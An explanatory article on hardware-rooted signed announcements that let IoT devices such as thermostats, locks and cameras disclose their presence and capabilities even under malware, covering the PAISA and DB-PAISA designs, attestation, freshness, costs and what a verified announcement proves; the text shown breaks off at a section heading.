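# Signed self-announcements from compromised devices, and what they could guarantee about an AI system's capabilities

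## What is a hardware-rooted announcement, and what was it made for?

A guest in a rented room usually can't tell which devices are sensing them. The thermostat may contain a motion detector and the smoke alarm may have an internet connection without looking any different. A hardware-rooted announcement, or beacon, is a proposed remedy. It is a short signed message that announces a device's presence and points to a description of what the device can sense and do. A protected part of the device's chip sends the message, so it goes out even when malware controls all of the device's ordinary software. What can the recipient conclude from such a message? Could the same kind of message truthfully disclose the capabilities of a deployed AI system, which has no fixed function?

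### Undisclosed devices, and how people look for them

A guest at a Tokyo hotel found a small lens under the television in her room, with a memory card inside it. Beresford's *Couple Check Tokyo Hotel Room for Cameras* reports that the manager confirmed it was a hidden camera, that police found the card empty, and that nobody knows who put it there. It is hard to say how common such finds are. *35,000 tickets about hidden cameras & other surveillance in Airbnb properties*, a 9to5Mac article based on a CNN investigation, reports that the rental platform Airbnb generated 35,000 support tickets about surveillance devices. KRDO, a station that carried the investigation, says this was over a decade. Since a ticket records a complaint, the figure reflects the number of worried guests more closely than the number of cameras.

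In March 2024 Airbnb announced a worldwide ban on indoor cameras. Hosts could previously keep cameras in common areas if they disclosed them in the listing and left them clearly visible, according to Michigan Public's *Airbnb bans all indoor security cameras* (2024). Both rules depend on the host to comply, and both cover only cameras. In *Caveat (IoT) Emptor*, Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik (2023) are just as concerned about devices that act on a room. Their examples are a guest with epilepsy who does not know that the smoke alarm triggers a strobe light, and a renter who does not know that someone can operate the door lock remotely.

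People can search a room for hidden cameras, with mixed results. Sami, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *LAPD*, recruited 379 participants, who found 46.0% of the hidden cameras with the naked eye. Commercial detectors shine red light around the room to make camera lenses reflect brightly, but other shiny surfaces reflect too. One such detector, the K18, found 62.3% of the cameras in one mode and 57.7% in another, with false positive rates of 26.9% and 35.2% respectively, according to an account of the same study in Desde Linux's *They unveiled a technique to detect hidden cameras*. The researchers' own phone app, which uses the laser depth sensor in some smartphones, found 88.9% of the cameras. The user must still pick out a suspicious object first and scan it from within a cone of about 20 degrees in front of the lens.

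Radio methods have different blind spots. A simple "bug detector" reacts to any transmission above a certain strength, so it can't distinguish a camera from a wireless meter that tracks the owner's electricity use, as *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Sensing Me!* (2020) points out. Traffic analysis gives more detail. Software records the wireless packets in the room and infers from their pattern what kind of device sent them. The survey *To See or Not to See* (2025) finds that this works for doorbells, bulbs and speakers as well as cameras, as long as the device has a wireless connection. Many small cameras only record to a memory card and send nothing to analyse. The classifiers are also probabilistic, and Jakkamsetti and colleagues expect them to make mistakes on newer devices and when an adversary tries to evade them.

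Detection is getting better. *SpyDir* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) located hidden cameras with an average error of about 20 centimetres by picking up the faint radio emissions that leak from a device's internal clock, whether or not the device is transmitting. The method needs a software-defined radio and a custom antenna board, and it works up to 3.6 metres away. Even if the guest knew exactly where a device was, they still wouldn't know what it records, for whom, or whether someone has tampered with its software.

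The alternative to searching for devices is for their owners to disclose them. Das, Degeling and colleagues (2018), in *Personalized Privacy Assistants for the Internet of Things*, observed that there was no uniform way to discover nearby devices, and built online registries in which owners describe what they have installed. A phone app then looks up the entries for the user's location. They deployed the system on two university campuses. Such a registry contains only what owners choose to enter, and if an owner forgets or declines to list a device, nobody can tell from the registry that it is missing.

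With a hardware-rooted announcement, the device discloses its own presence, so its owner doesn't have to. The manufacturer builds the announcement in, and malware cannot switch it off. However, it covers only devices whose makers take part. A deliberately hidden camera is unlikely to announce itself, and Jakkamsetti and colleagues concede that error-prone search methods remain the only option for hidden and non-compliant devices.

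### Hashes, signatures and the protected part of a chip

The guarantee relies on a few standard tools of computer security. One is a *hash* function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing a single bit changes it, so comparing hashes shows whether two copies of a thermostat's program are identical.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of linked keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If a camera signs a message containing the time 14:05 and malware changes the time to 15:05, the check on the guest's phone fails. A signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

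The phone also needs a way to check that a public key belongs to a real camera. It can do this with a *certificate*, a signed statement that ties a key to its owner. A phone that already trusts a manufacturer's key can accept that manufacturer's certificate for a camera it has never encountered.

Signing an announcement doesn't help if malware can read the private key, so the key is kept in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor whose code and data the rest of the machine's software cannot read or change. Arm's TrustZone, a common version, divides a chip into a secure region and a normal region. In a thermostat, the program that reads the temperature would run in the normal region, and the signing key would sit in the secure one. When normal code tries to access secure memory, the hardware raises a fault and hands control to the secure region. The manufacturer can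 also assign a timer or a network connection to the secure region. *Software compromise* here means that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system.

The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In their conference slides, Jakkamsetti and colleagues list the TCB as the protected announcement software and the settings that reserve peripherals for it. In the usual, wider sense of the term, the TCB also includes the chip that enforces the division. The thermostat's temperature program is outside the TCB, so a bug in it should not be able to falsify an announcement.

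### Measurement, attestation and freshness

A *measurement* is a hash of code or data, taken for comparison with an expected value, and *attestation* is a signed report of such measurements. The common vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the task force's architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS, and defines seven roles. Four of them supply policies, reference values and manufacturers' assurances, and the other three carry out the exchange. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* compares that evidence with reference values, and the *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. In the RFC's passport analogy, the citizen is the attester, the agency that examines the birth certificate and issues the passport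 is the verifier, and the immigration desk is the relying party.

Attestation gives the desk information only about a system's trustworthiness, so the desk must still decide whether to trust that system. Birkholz and colleagues describe trust as "a choice one makes about another system" and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that may inform the choice.

In the Irvine announcement designs, one machine plays several roles. The guest's phone is the relying party. The device's secure region hashes the software in the normal region, compares the result with a value that the manufacturer stored in the secure region, and signs the outcome, so it also does part of the verifier's work. The phone therefore doesn't need a record of the correct software for every thermostat, but the guest has to place more trust in the secure region and in whoever put the expected value there.

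A signature does not expire by itself. Malware could record a healthy device's message on Monday, infect the device on Tuesday and play the recording to a guest on Wednesday, and the signature would still check out. *Freshness* is the assurance that a message describes the present. RFC 9334 gives three ways to get it:

- The attester includes a signed timestamp, which requires a clock that the receiver can trust.
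- The receiver sends an unpredictable number, a *nonce*, and the attester signs it together with its evidence. The signature must then be newer than the number.
- A third party periodically sends both sides a shared identifier for the current period.

All of them leave a gap, because a device's state can change immediately after it signs. Birkholz and colleagues describe the aim as narrowing the gap to one the receiver will accept.

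### Detecting tampering and guaranteeing an action

A *root of trust* is the component at the bottom of such a scheme, which has to be trusted because nothing beneath it produces evidence about it. Most roots of trust for small devices are *passive*, meaning they can prove to an outsider that the software is intact or that an update took place, but cannot make the device do anything.

*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) uses an industrial network to illustrate the problem. An operator discovers a large-scale infection and orders every device to erase itself and reinstall its software. The malware on each device receives the order first and discards it. The devices' roots of trust are uncompromised but never run, so someone has to visit the devices one by one.

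An *active* root of trust can make something happen on time. Earlier designs, Cider and Lazarus, did this with a timer that periodically forced trusted code to run. Cider needed an additional processor and Lazarus needed TrustZone, and either costs more than the cheapest chips. GAROTA was the first active design for those chips, which have a few kilobytes of working memory and no operating system, and it is the forerunner of the announcement schemes.

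It works through interrupts, the hardware signals that make a processor pause its current task. The manufacturer chooses a trigger and the trusted code that must run when the trigger fires. A small added circuit monitors the processor's signals, including which instruction is running and which memory address it is writing to. If other software tries to alter the trusted code, disable the trigger or interrupt the code partway through, the circuit resets the chip. The trusted code runs first after a reset, so interference only causes it to run again.

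Aliaj and colleagues built three examples on a version of the MSP430, a low-power Texas Instruments chip: a temperature sensor that always sounds its alarm above a threshold, a task that always runs on schedule, and a receiver that always processes a remote reset command. The circuit added 4.8% to the chip's registers and 2.3% to its logic cells. They proved by computer that the circuit meets its specification. The proof does not cover the trusted code, and they leave it to the person who installs that code to make sure it is correct.

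Researchers disagree about whether TEEs are passive or active roots of trust. Aliaj and colleagues call TrustZone a passive root of trust, on which the Lazarus system built an active one. Jakkamsetti and colleagues count TEEs as active because the hardware blocks violations as they occur. For announcements, the configuration matters more than the label. If a secure region only guards a key, it signs a message when it receives a request, and malware can prevent that request. If the region also has a timer that the normal software cannot block and a network connection that it cannot occupy, the message goes out without a request.

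### PAISA, DB-PAISA and the devices they suit

Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik, at the University of California, Irvine, used TrustZone in this way for PAISA (Privacy-Agile IoT Sensing and Actuation), which they presented at the security conference ACM CCS in 2023. PAISA is meant to ensure that everyone near a participating device, not just its owner, learns of its presence and capabilities at regular intervals, unless someone attacks the hardware physically or cuts the power. It runs on chips already on sale, whereas GAROTA needs a modified chip. *DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2024), published in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2025, describes a version in which devices respond to requests from a phone. This avoids constant radio traffic and interruptions when no new visitor is around. Both systems are research prototypes, and their designers exclude devices such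 as pacemakers on principle, because these should not broadcast their presence to strangers.

The main targets are cheap devices such as bulbs, locks, plugs and alarms, which Bagayatkar and colleagues describe as "geared for executing simple tasks". These are *fixed-function devices*, meaning that each does a few things, which its hardware and program together determine. An Amazon smart plug has a switch and no sensors, so even malicious software cannot make it film a room. A Blink Mini camera has a lens, a microphone and a speaker, and its program determines whether the owner or a stranger gets the pictures.

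An announcement conveys a device's *declared capability*, meaning what the device, or whoever is responsible for it, reports that it can do, as distinct from what it can actually do. The declaration is in a *manifest*, a signed description that the announcement points to. The manufacturer decides what the manifest includes. Jakkamsetti and colleagues give a sample manifest for a Google thermostat, which lists sensors for temperature, humidity, proximity, motion and light, and includes "control temperature and humidity indoors" among the device's purposes.

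Declared and actual capability can differ even in a device this simple. In one of the PAISA paper's examples, malware infects a motion detector in a rental and starts reporting the guest's movements to an outsider. The manifest still lists the right sensor, but the stated purpose is now false. PAISA therefore sends the result of the software check along with the pointer to the manifest, and a guest whose phone shows a failed check should disregard the description. Sending both works because a motion detector has one correct program, which its manufacturer can describe in a few lines.

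## How does a device with compromised software still announce itself on time?

A PAISA device can announce itself no matter what malware on it does, because the manufacturer has put everything the announcement needs in the secure region: a signing key, a timer, control of the radio, and the code that uses them. Jakkamsetti and colleagues' protocol has three phases: registration, which happens once in the factory; boot, which runs each time the device starts; and runtime, which repeats while the device stays on.

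### Registration

The manufacturer's server computes a hash of the device's ordinary software and installs that software in the normal region. It installs the announcement software in the secure region, along with a device ID, the expected hash, the manufacturer's public key, the current time and a link to the manifest. The announcement software then generates the device's key pair and outputs only the public key, so the private key never has to leave the chip.

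The server adds the public key and the expected hash to the manifest, signs the manifest and posts it online. The signature lets a third party host the file without being able to alter it unnoticed. The announcement will carry a shortened web address from a service such as Bitly, so the manifest also contains the full address. If the short link leads somewhere else, the phone can detect the mismatch. A status entry lets the manufacturer mark a device as revoked, for instance after a theft.

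The manufacturer also decides how often the device announces itself. Jakkamsetti and colleagues do not advocate letting owners set the interval, presumably because a landlord could set it to a year.

Every software update changes the hash, so the manufacturer must revise and re-sign the manifest. The secure region would also have to check and install the update. Jakkamsetti and colleagues describe this as an extension and expect it to resemble existing secure-update schemes.

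### Boot

An announcement needs a trustworthy timestamp, or malware could replay an old one. Most cheap devices have no clock that keeps running when the power is off, so a PAISA device gets the time from the manufacturer's server whenever it starts. This takes three signed messages:

1. The device sends its ID, a nonce and the last time it received from the server.
2. The server compares that time with its own records and checks the signature. It replies with the current time, the device's nonce and a nonce of its own.
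3. The device checks the reply, adopts the new time and sends an acknowledgement. The server stores the new time for the next comparison.

From then on, the device works out the current time by adding the secure timer's count to the time the server gave. Timers drift, so Jakkamsetti and colleagues recommend repeating the exchange at regular intervals.

Malware on the device cannot block this exchange, but someone elsewhere on the internet can. Jakkamsetti and colleagues reply that a device which cannot synchronise has not resumed its activity, so it has nothing to announce. That works only if the device does nothing until it has synchronised, which makes it depend on the server. The design assumes that the server is always reachable, but a thermostat that restarted during an internet outage would have to wait for the connection before it could heat the room.

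### Runtime

Once the device is running, the secure timer starts two jobs. The *attest* job checks the ordinary software against the expected hash and records a pass or fail with the time of the check. The *announce* job assembles, signs and broadcasts a message.

Jakkamsetti and colleagues recommend that the device check its software each time it announces itself, so that each announcement carries a new result. A weaker device could check its software once a day and announce itself every ten seconds. A guest would then know only that the software passed its last check, which might have been almost 24 hours ago.

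The check has to run without interruption. Otherwise, malware could pause the hashing and move itself into memory that the check had already covered (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026, *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*).

On the receiving side, an app on the guest's phone takes these steps:

1. It compares the timestamp with the phone's own clock and discards the message if it is too old.
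2. It downloads the manifest from the link and checks the manufacturer's signature on it.
3. It takes the device's public key from the manifest and uses it to check the signature on the announcement.
4. It reads the result of the software check and warns the user if the device failed.

The phone never connects to the device but needs internet access to fetch the manifest, and a curious manufacturer could link several downloads to the same visitor. Jakkamsetti and colleagues suggest using an anonymity network such as Tor, but their prototype does not include one.

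### Why malware cannot hold the message back

The announcement timer belongs to the secure region, and its interrupt has the highest priority on the chip. When the timer fires, the processor interrupts whatever code is running and runs the announcement code. This happens even if malware controls the whole normal region and tries to prevent the announcement by keeping the processor busy with an endless loop or a stream of interrupts.

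The priority setting is essential because the prototype uses TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for small chips. *SMARM+* (2026), a paper on attestation for real-time devices, points out that normal code can interrupt secure code on these chips unless the secure region prevents it. PAISA stores the timer and priority settings in the secure region, and the chip checks them at every start.

Malware could also try to monopolise the radio. In the prototype, only the secure region can use the serial link between the main chip and its radio. Ordinary software passes its data to a small routine in that region, which forwards the data but always sends announcements first. This makes the radio's driver software part of the TCB. A second radio could carry ordinary traffic separately, but it would add to the cost and energy use of a cheap device.

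Finally, malware could try to change the settings or use the reserved timer directly. This triggers a hardware fault, and the secure region responds by resetting the chip. The device sends a new announcement as soon as it restarts, before any normal activity. If malware keeps causing faults, the device keeps restarting, so visitors still receive its announcements even though it no longer works as a thermostat.

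Besides physical attacks and power cuts, Jakkamsetti and colleagues exclude radio jamming from the guarantee.

### The 116-byte message

PAISA sends each announcement in a WiFi *beacon frame*, the kind of short message routers use to advertise their network names. Any phone in range can read it without connecting to a network. The message goes straight from device to phone, so an attacker elsewhere on the internet cannot intercept it. If the device sent packets through the WiFi router instead, visitors' phones would have to join that network, and everyone would have to trust the router to pass the packets on.

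A beacon frame has a field for manufacturers' own data, which holds at most 255 bytes. The announcement takes up less than half of that:

| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 32 | A random value, new for each message |
| Time | 4 | The device's current time, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Link | 11 | The shortened address of the manifest |
| Attestation report | 5 | One byte for pass or fail, four for the time of the check |
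| Signature | 64 | An elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA) |
| **Total** | **116** | |

The signature takes up more than half of the message. The description of the device takes up only 11 bytes, because the manifest is stored elsewhere. The manifest was 2,857 bytes in the prototype and could reach hundreds of kilobytes with longer descriptions and certificates. The signature also covers the device ID, which is in the manifest but not in the message.

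The whole frame, including headers, is 240 bytes long. Jakkamsetti and colleagues observed ordinary router beacons of between 200 and 450 bytes, so a PAISA device adds about as much wireless traffic per message as another router would.

### What an announcement costs

Jakkamsetti and colleagues built the device from a radio board and an NXP LPC55S69 development board, which has a 150 MHz Arm processor with TrustZone-M. The device normally read a temperature sensor every second and sent the reading to a server. A Google Pixel 6 phone represented the visitor. The researchers repeated each measurement 50 times.

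An announcement took 236 milliseconds (ms) on average. Signing took about 230 ms of that, even with the board's cryptographic accelerator. Hashing 64 kilobytes of software took about 1 ms, and handing the message to the radio took about 0.14 ms. Starting up took about 1.3 seconds, mostly for the exchange with the time server. The phone took 1.07 seconds to process a message, though this varied with the manifest's download time. It can process messages from several devices at once, so a room full of devices should not take much longer.

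On this board, then, attesting the software takes almost no time and signing takes much longer, but that does not hold for every chip. When Joia Neto and colleagues ran an uninterrupted check of 256 kilobytes on another setup with the same type of processor core, the operating system lost 238 ms. Hashing the same amount at the NXP board's rate would take about 4 ms.

The device cannot do its ordinary work while it prepares an announcement. Jakkamsetti and colleagues express the share of processor time left over as

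U = t_normal / (t_normal + t_ann)

where t_normal is the time for ordinary work between two announcements and t_ann is the time one announcement takes, which they round to 250 ms. With a one-second interval, U is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. With a 100-second interval it is 100 / 100.25, or about 99.7%, but a visitor might wait 100 seconds to learn about the device. An interval of ten seconds would leave 97.6%.

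They suggest two ways to soften the trade-off. A smart speaker could sign a whole day's announcements at midnight and release them one by one. But the signature also covers the software check, so by evening the check's result would be many hours old. Alternatively, a hub could announce a group of simple devices, such as light bulbs, in a single message.

### The device's own clock

The formula understates the effect on the device's ordinary work. Many small devices run a real-time operating system, which keeps time by counting a regular interrupt called a tick. While secure code runs uninterrupted, the ticks can't get through. The chip remembers one missed tick and discards the rest, so the operating system's clock falls behind. Joia Neto and colleagues give the number of lost ticks as

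lost = max(0, ⌊(φ + A) / T⌋ − 1)

where A is how long the secure code runs, T is the time between ticks and φ is the time since the last tick when the secure code starts. The brackets mean rounding down. With a tick every millisecond, a 236 ms announcement loses about 235 ticks. A device that announced itself every ten seconds would lose roughly 34 minutes a day on its operating system's clock. The timestamps in the announcements would stay correct, because they come from the secure timer.

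Bagayatkar and colleagues measured this side effect on the same NXP board, using a task meant to read a temperature every five seconds. When the secure region signed a message every second, the task ran an average of 2.13 seconds late, or 43% of the five-second interval. With 80% of the processor left, one would expect a delay of only 25%. The delay fell to 0.56 seconds with a message every three seconds and to 0.15 seconds with one every ten.

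A late temperature reading does little harm, but a late motor command might do more. When Joia Neto and colleagues froze the ticks of a simulated motor controller once, for 19 ms, the controller missed its next scheduled correction and the motor's position was off by up to 3.2 degrees. An announcement lasts about twelve times as long as that freeze. In *Security and Privacy of Current and Emerging IoT Devices and Systems*, their report on a 2024 seminar, Crispo, Dmitrienko and colleagues write more generally that engineers often treat safety and security requirements separately, although security measures introduce delays and interruptions that can matter a great deal in a safety-critical system.

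Joia Neto and colleagues correct the clock by having the secure region count ticks for the operating system, then update the system's timers and waiting tasks before handing back control. This took 118 lines of code for FreeRTOS and kept its clock correct to within one tick. They tested it with software checks, patches and other security services, but not with announcements. Even with this fix, the device cannot act for a quarter of a second, so a fast control loop would need a second processor core or a quicker way to sign.

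### Answering only on request

With DB-PAISA, the device signs an announcement only when it receives a request from a phone. The guest opens an app, which broadcasts an 18-byte request containing a protocol identifier and a 12-byte nonce. Each participating device nearby replies with a signed message that includes the nonce. The nonce shows that the reply is new, so the time server is unnecessary. The device uses its secure timer only to report how long ago it last checked its software. In the prototype, it runs this check every five minutes.

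The timer and the radio link belong to the device's secure region and have the highest interrupt priorities, so malware can't discard a request or delay the reply.

The new difficulty is that requests from outside could overload the device. Requests carry no signature, because a visitor has no prior relationship with the device, so anyone in radio range can send as many as they like. If each request triggered a 233 ms reply, five a second would occupy the processor completely. A crowd arriving at a concert could accidentally cause the same overload.

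DB-PAISA deals with this by pooling requests. The first request starts a timer, set to one second in the prototype. The device collects the nonces of all requests that arrive in that time and signs one reply containing them all. Each phone looks for its own nonce in the list. Requests that arrive during signing go into a second list for the next reply.

The radio's message size limits how many nonces the pool can hold. DB-PAISA uses Bluetooth 5, whose broadcasts can carry up to 1,650 bytes. A reply with one nonce takes 114 bytes and each further nonce adds 12, so one broadcast can hold up to 129 nonces. The 255-byte field in a WiFi beacon would hold only about a dozen.

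In tests with one request a second, replying to each request separately delayed the temperature task by 2.13 seconds. Pooling requests for one second reduced the delay to 0.88 seconds, and pooling them for five seconds reduced it to 0.26 seconds. But a longer pool keeps visitors waiting, and someone who walks past before the reply arrives may wrongly conclude that no devices are nearby. Bagayatkar and colleagues call this a false sense of privacy and recommend pooling for no more than a few seconds.

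A determined attacker can still overload the device by filling the pool repeatedly, because the device signs as soon as the pool is full instead of waiting for the timer. At 129 nonces per reply and 233 ms per signature, about 550 requests a second would keep the processor signing continuously. Bagayatkar and colleagues therefore describe their defence against floods as partial.

Bagayatkar and colleagues discuss two further measures. The device could delete waiting requests at random, a known defence against similar floods on web servers, although this would leave some genuine visitors without an answer. It could also replace the signature with a code based on a shared secret key, which takes much less computation. Visitors' phones don't have that key, so the manufacturer would have to check every reply. They reject this option because the manufacturer's server would become a bottleneck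 and an attractive target.

### Broadcasting and replying compared

For a fair comparison, Bagayatkar and colleagues moved PAISA's broadcasts to Bluetooth and ran both systems on the same hardware. Here are the results for a one-second broadcast interval and a one-second pool, except that the phone's waiting time for a reply is without pooling:

| | Broadcast | Reply on request |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time used, hotel scenario | 19.0% | 5.6% with a request every second, 1.1% with one every ten |
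| Current drawn by the whole device | 68.8 mA | 109.9 mA |
| Time until the phone shows the device | 1.3 s after the broadcast arrives | 3.6 s after the request |
| Source of freshness | Time from the manufacturer's server | The visitor's nonce |
| Who determines the workload | The manufacturer | Anyone in radio range |

Replying on request saves processor time but uses more electricity, because the device has to listen all the time, while a broadcasting device can turn its radio off between messages. The gap widens as broadcasts become rarer. At a five-second interval, broadcasting draws 44.9 milliamperes (mA) and replying draws 106.7 mA. Bagayatkar and colleagues could not measure the radio board directly, so they took its consumption from the maker's documentation. They note that the board uses more power than mainstream Bluetooth chips, so an integrated radio would narrow the gap. On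 these figures, broadcasting is the better choice for a battery-powered lock, but listening for requests is practical for a mains-powered camera.

The savings in processor time and traffic depend heavily on how many visitors there are. Bagayatkar and colleagues imagined a concert hall that is crowded for 8 hours a day and a hotel that is crowded for 16, with ten requests an hour the rest of the time. Traffic fell by 70.5% in the concert hall and 40.1% in the hotel. Nearly all of that comes from the quiet hours. They count 18 bytes for a request and 100 for a reply, against 128 for a broadcast, so in a room that was always crowded the two methods would send about the same amount. (Elsewhere they give 114 bytes as the minimum for a reply, which would remove even that small advantage.)

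The reported savings in processor time under constant requests are about 30% in the concert hall and 65% in the hotel. These figures are probably swapped, since the hotel is crowded for twice as long and should save less.

The broadcast interval also affects processor load. Broadcasting every five seconds takes only 4.5% of the processor's time, less than replying to a request every second with a one-second pool.

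Visitors may not notice much difference in speed between broadcasts and requests. A broadcast appears on the phone 1.3 seconds after it arrives, but the visitor first waits half the broadcast interval on average. If the device broadcasts every 4.5 seconds, the average total is about 3.6 seconds, the same as for a request. With longer intervals, requests are faster.

Bagayatkar and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A device would normally wait for requests, switch to broadcasting when many arrive in quick succession, and switch back after a set period. The phone would not need to know which method a device was using, because the messages have almost the same format. Switching to broadcasting would also help with floods, because extra requests don't make a broadcasting device sign more often. They describe the combination as easy to build, but they measured only the separate methods.

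### Variants and later work

The same paper adapts the idea to factories and warehouses, where an owner may have thousands of devices and want to know which ones are working, reachable and free of malware. In this variant, IM-PAISA, devices respond only to requests that the owner has signed. They check their software each time and encrypt the reply with a key shared with the owner, so an eavesdropper can't count or track them. Signed requests bring back the problem of floods in another form, because a device has to do a lot of computation to find out that a request is false.

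Another design, DIAL, by Kaplan and colleagues (2023), does not use a TEE. Each device carries a tag that a visitor can tap with a phone, and a buzzer or a precise radio signal helps the visitor find it. Bagayatkar and colleagues object that the visitor must reach the device, and that few cheap devices have the necessary parts. However, DIAL shows where a device is, which neither PAISA nor DB-PAISA can do reliably.

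The closest research since DB-PAISA has mostly addressed parts of the problem, such as the clock repair by Joia Neto and colleagues. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) presents TRAIN, a protocol that checks the software on a whole network of very simple devices at the same time. It is designed to cope with changes between a check and the moment someone relies on the result, a gap that PAISA's periodic checks leave open. TRAIN keeps overhead low by using codes based on secret keys instead of signatures. An operator who holds the keys can verify these codes, but a passing guest could not.

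Crispo and colleagues listed the lack of standards among the obstacles to uniform privacy protection, and some work on standards is now under way. *APIX IoT Device Profile* (Rehfeld, 2026) proposes a common protocol for connected devices to signal their presence. It would make descriptions of each class of device public and keep records of individual devices private. The proposal is a single author's draft that expires on 17 December 2026 unless he renews it. Its announcements are meant for autonomous software agents looking for devices they can use, whereas PAISA's are meant for people who want to know what devices are in the room.

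## What do a verified announcement and a silence each prove?

A guest's phone receives an announcement, fetches the manifest and checks both signatures. The screen then shows a thermostat, a list of sensors, a purpose and a mark showing that the software passed its check. These are separate claims backed by different evidence, so some can be false while the rest are true.

| Claim | What supports it | When it fails |
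|---|---|---|
| A registered device signed this message | The private key in the device's secure region, and the manufacturer's signature on the matching public key | Someone extracts the key, other software in the secure region leaks it, or the manufacturer registers the wrong device |
| It did so recently | The manufacturer's time plus the secure timer (PAISA), or the visitor's nonce (DB-PAISA) | A clock is wrong, or an attacker repeats the message within the delay that the phone tolerates |
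| The stored program matched, or did not match, the registered hash at the last check | The secure region's own comparison | The program has changed since, or an attack has left the stored program alone |
| The manufacturer described the device this way | The manufacturer's signature on the manifest | Someone steals the manufacturer's key. The description itself can be wrong while every check succeeds |
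| The device is nearby | Only the fact that the phone received the signal | Someone relays the message from elsewhere |

The list of sensors in the description is the manufacturer's statement, and nothing on the device counts them. If the list left out a microphone, every check on the phone would still succeed. The description is easy to overrate because it appears on the screen next to things the device has measured.

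The manufacturer may not know some of the manifest's entries. The sample fields that Jakkamsetti and colleagues suggest include the owner's ID and the deployment's purpose and location, all of which depend on the buyer. If the owner moves the device, someone has to update the manifest. Lists of a device's parts can also vary. In the same paper, a table of commercial devices lists four sensors for a Google Nest thermostat, while the sample manifest for a Google thermostat adds a proximity sensor. The difference hardly matters in an illustration, but a guest would have no way to tell which list was right.

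Bagayatkar and colleagues make the list of sensors and actuators mandatory and their purposes optional. This is sensible, because the list remains much more reliable than the stated purposes once malware is on the device.

### A hacked motion detector

Suppose the motion detector in a rental checks its software and announces itself every ten seconds. Its manifest lists one motion sensor, for switching on the lights. At three seconds past two o'clock, malware overwrites that software and starts sending the guest's movements to a stranger.

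Seven seconds later, the secure timer fires. The program's hash no longer matches the registered one, so the secure region records a failure. It signs and broadcasts an announcement with the current time, the usual link and the failed result. On the guest's phone, the signatures are valid and the message is fresh. The manifest still gives the harmless purpose, but the app warns that someone may have compromised the device.

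The attacker therefore could not hide the device or pass off the new program as the old one, even with total control of the ordinary software. The guest knows that a registered device is present and that it is running something the manufacturer did not register, but not what the new program does. A fail doesn't prove an attack, since an owner who installed their own software would cause the same result.

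PAISA's rule that the guest should disregard the description after a failed check arguably discards too much. Malware can't add a microphone to a motion detector, so the hardware inventory is still useful as an upper limit on what the device can sense or do, though Jakkamsetti and colleagues do not argue this. The hacked detector can reveal when someone moves, but it can't record a conversation or unlock the door.

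How much comfort this gives depends on the device. The cap is tight for a motion detector and very loose for a camera with a microphone. It also depends on some conditions that no signature can guarantee:

- The inventory has to be complete.
- Nobody can have opened the case and added a part.
- The guest has to consider what a sensor can reveal, and not only what it is for. A record of movement shows when the room is empty and when the guest is asleep.

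The cap also applies to one device at a time. An attacker might use a hacked detector's radio to reach a camera on the same network.

### Changes between checks

The hacked detector failed its check because the malware was still there when the timer fired. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* describes malware that infects a device, stays active for a while, then erases itself and restores the original program before the next check, so every check passes. Researchers call the interval between checks a TOCTOU window, short for "time of check to time of use".

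Jakkamsetti and colleagues understate this problem in a footnote. They write that a successful daily check confirms that nobody has compromised the device for at least the last 24 hours. But malware could have come and gone the day before, or arrived a minute after the check.

DB-PAISA checks the device every five minutes, but malware that needed ten seconds to erase itself could still be active for 290 of every 300 seconds if the attacker could reinfect the device after each check. A fixed schedule makes this easier because the attacker can predict the next check.

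More frequent checks shrink the window. They would take little time on the NXP board, where hashing is fast. Bagayatkar and colleagues considered a check at every request, but kept checks and replies separate for the sake of weak devices that do safety-critical work. Checking is much slower on the simplest chips. An MSP430 at 8 MHz takes about 450 ms to compute a keyed hash over 4 kilobytes, so a check every second would occupy almost half of its time.

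Different hardware can close the window altogether. TRAIN, the network protocol mentioned earlier, builds on either of two such designs. One, RATA, records the time of the last write to program memory and stores it where no software can alter it. The device then attests to that 32-byte record instead of the whole program. Malware can't hide by restoring the original program, because the restoration is also recorded as a write. The other design, CASU, resets the chip if anything except an authorised update tries to change the program. Like GAROTA, both need circuits that ordinary chips lack.

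Passes from several devices in a room also don't prove that all of them were clean at the same time, if the devices ran their checks at different times. Suppose the lock passes its check at noon, malware infects it at 12:01, and the camera passes its check at 12:02. A guest who sees both passes may conclude that both devices are clean, but the lock was already infected when the camera ran its check. PAISA has this problem because its devices check themselves independently. TRAIN largely avoids it by having devices run their checks simultaneously.

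There is no agreed interval between checks, and Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no practical standard in earlier studies. Keylime, a framework based on a security chip called a TPM, checks every two seconds by default. Hsu and colleagues considered this too demanding for large networks, so they chose 30 to 60 minutes for *ESAU*, their scheme for attesting large numbers of devices through a cloud service. The interval behind a claim of "recently checked" can therefore be up to 1,800 times longer in ESAU than in Keylime. Each ESAU device also checks itself every two to five seconds and has to report any change, but a TPM only responds to commands, so malware might be able to hold that report back until the next full check.

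It also matters how the device carries out the check. SMARM, an alternative to uninterrupted checks that *SMARM+* adapts to common real-time operating systems, divides the memory into blocks and lets ordinary software run between one block and the next. To stop malware from dodging the check, it measures the blocks in a secret random order. The malware's best strategy is to jump to another block after each measurement. With n blocks, it has a chance of 1 − 1/n of escaping each time, so its chance of escaping the whole check is

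(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Seven passes in a row bring this below 0.1%. A single byte for pass or fail would look the same after one pass as after seven, so a receiver would need to know which method the device uses.

### Attacks that leave the stored program intact

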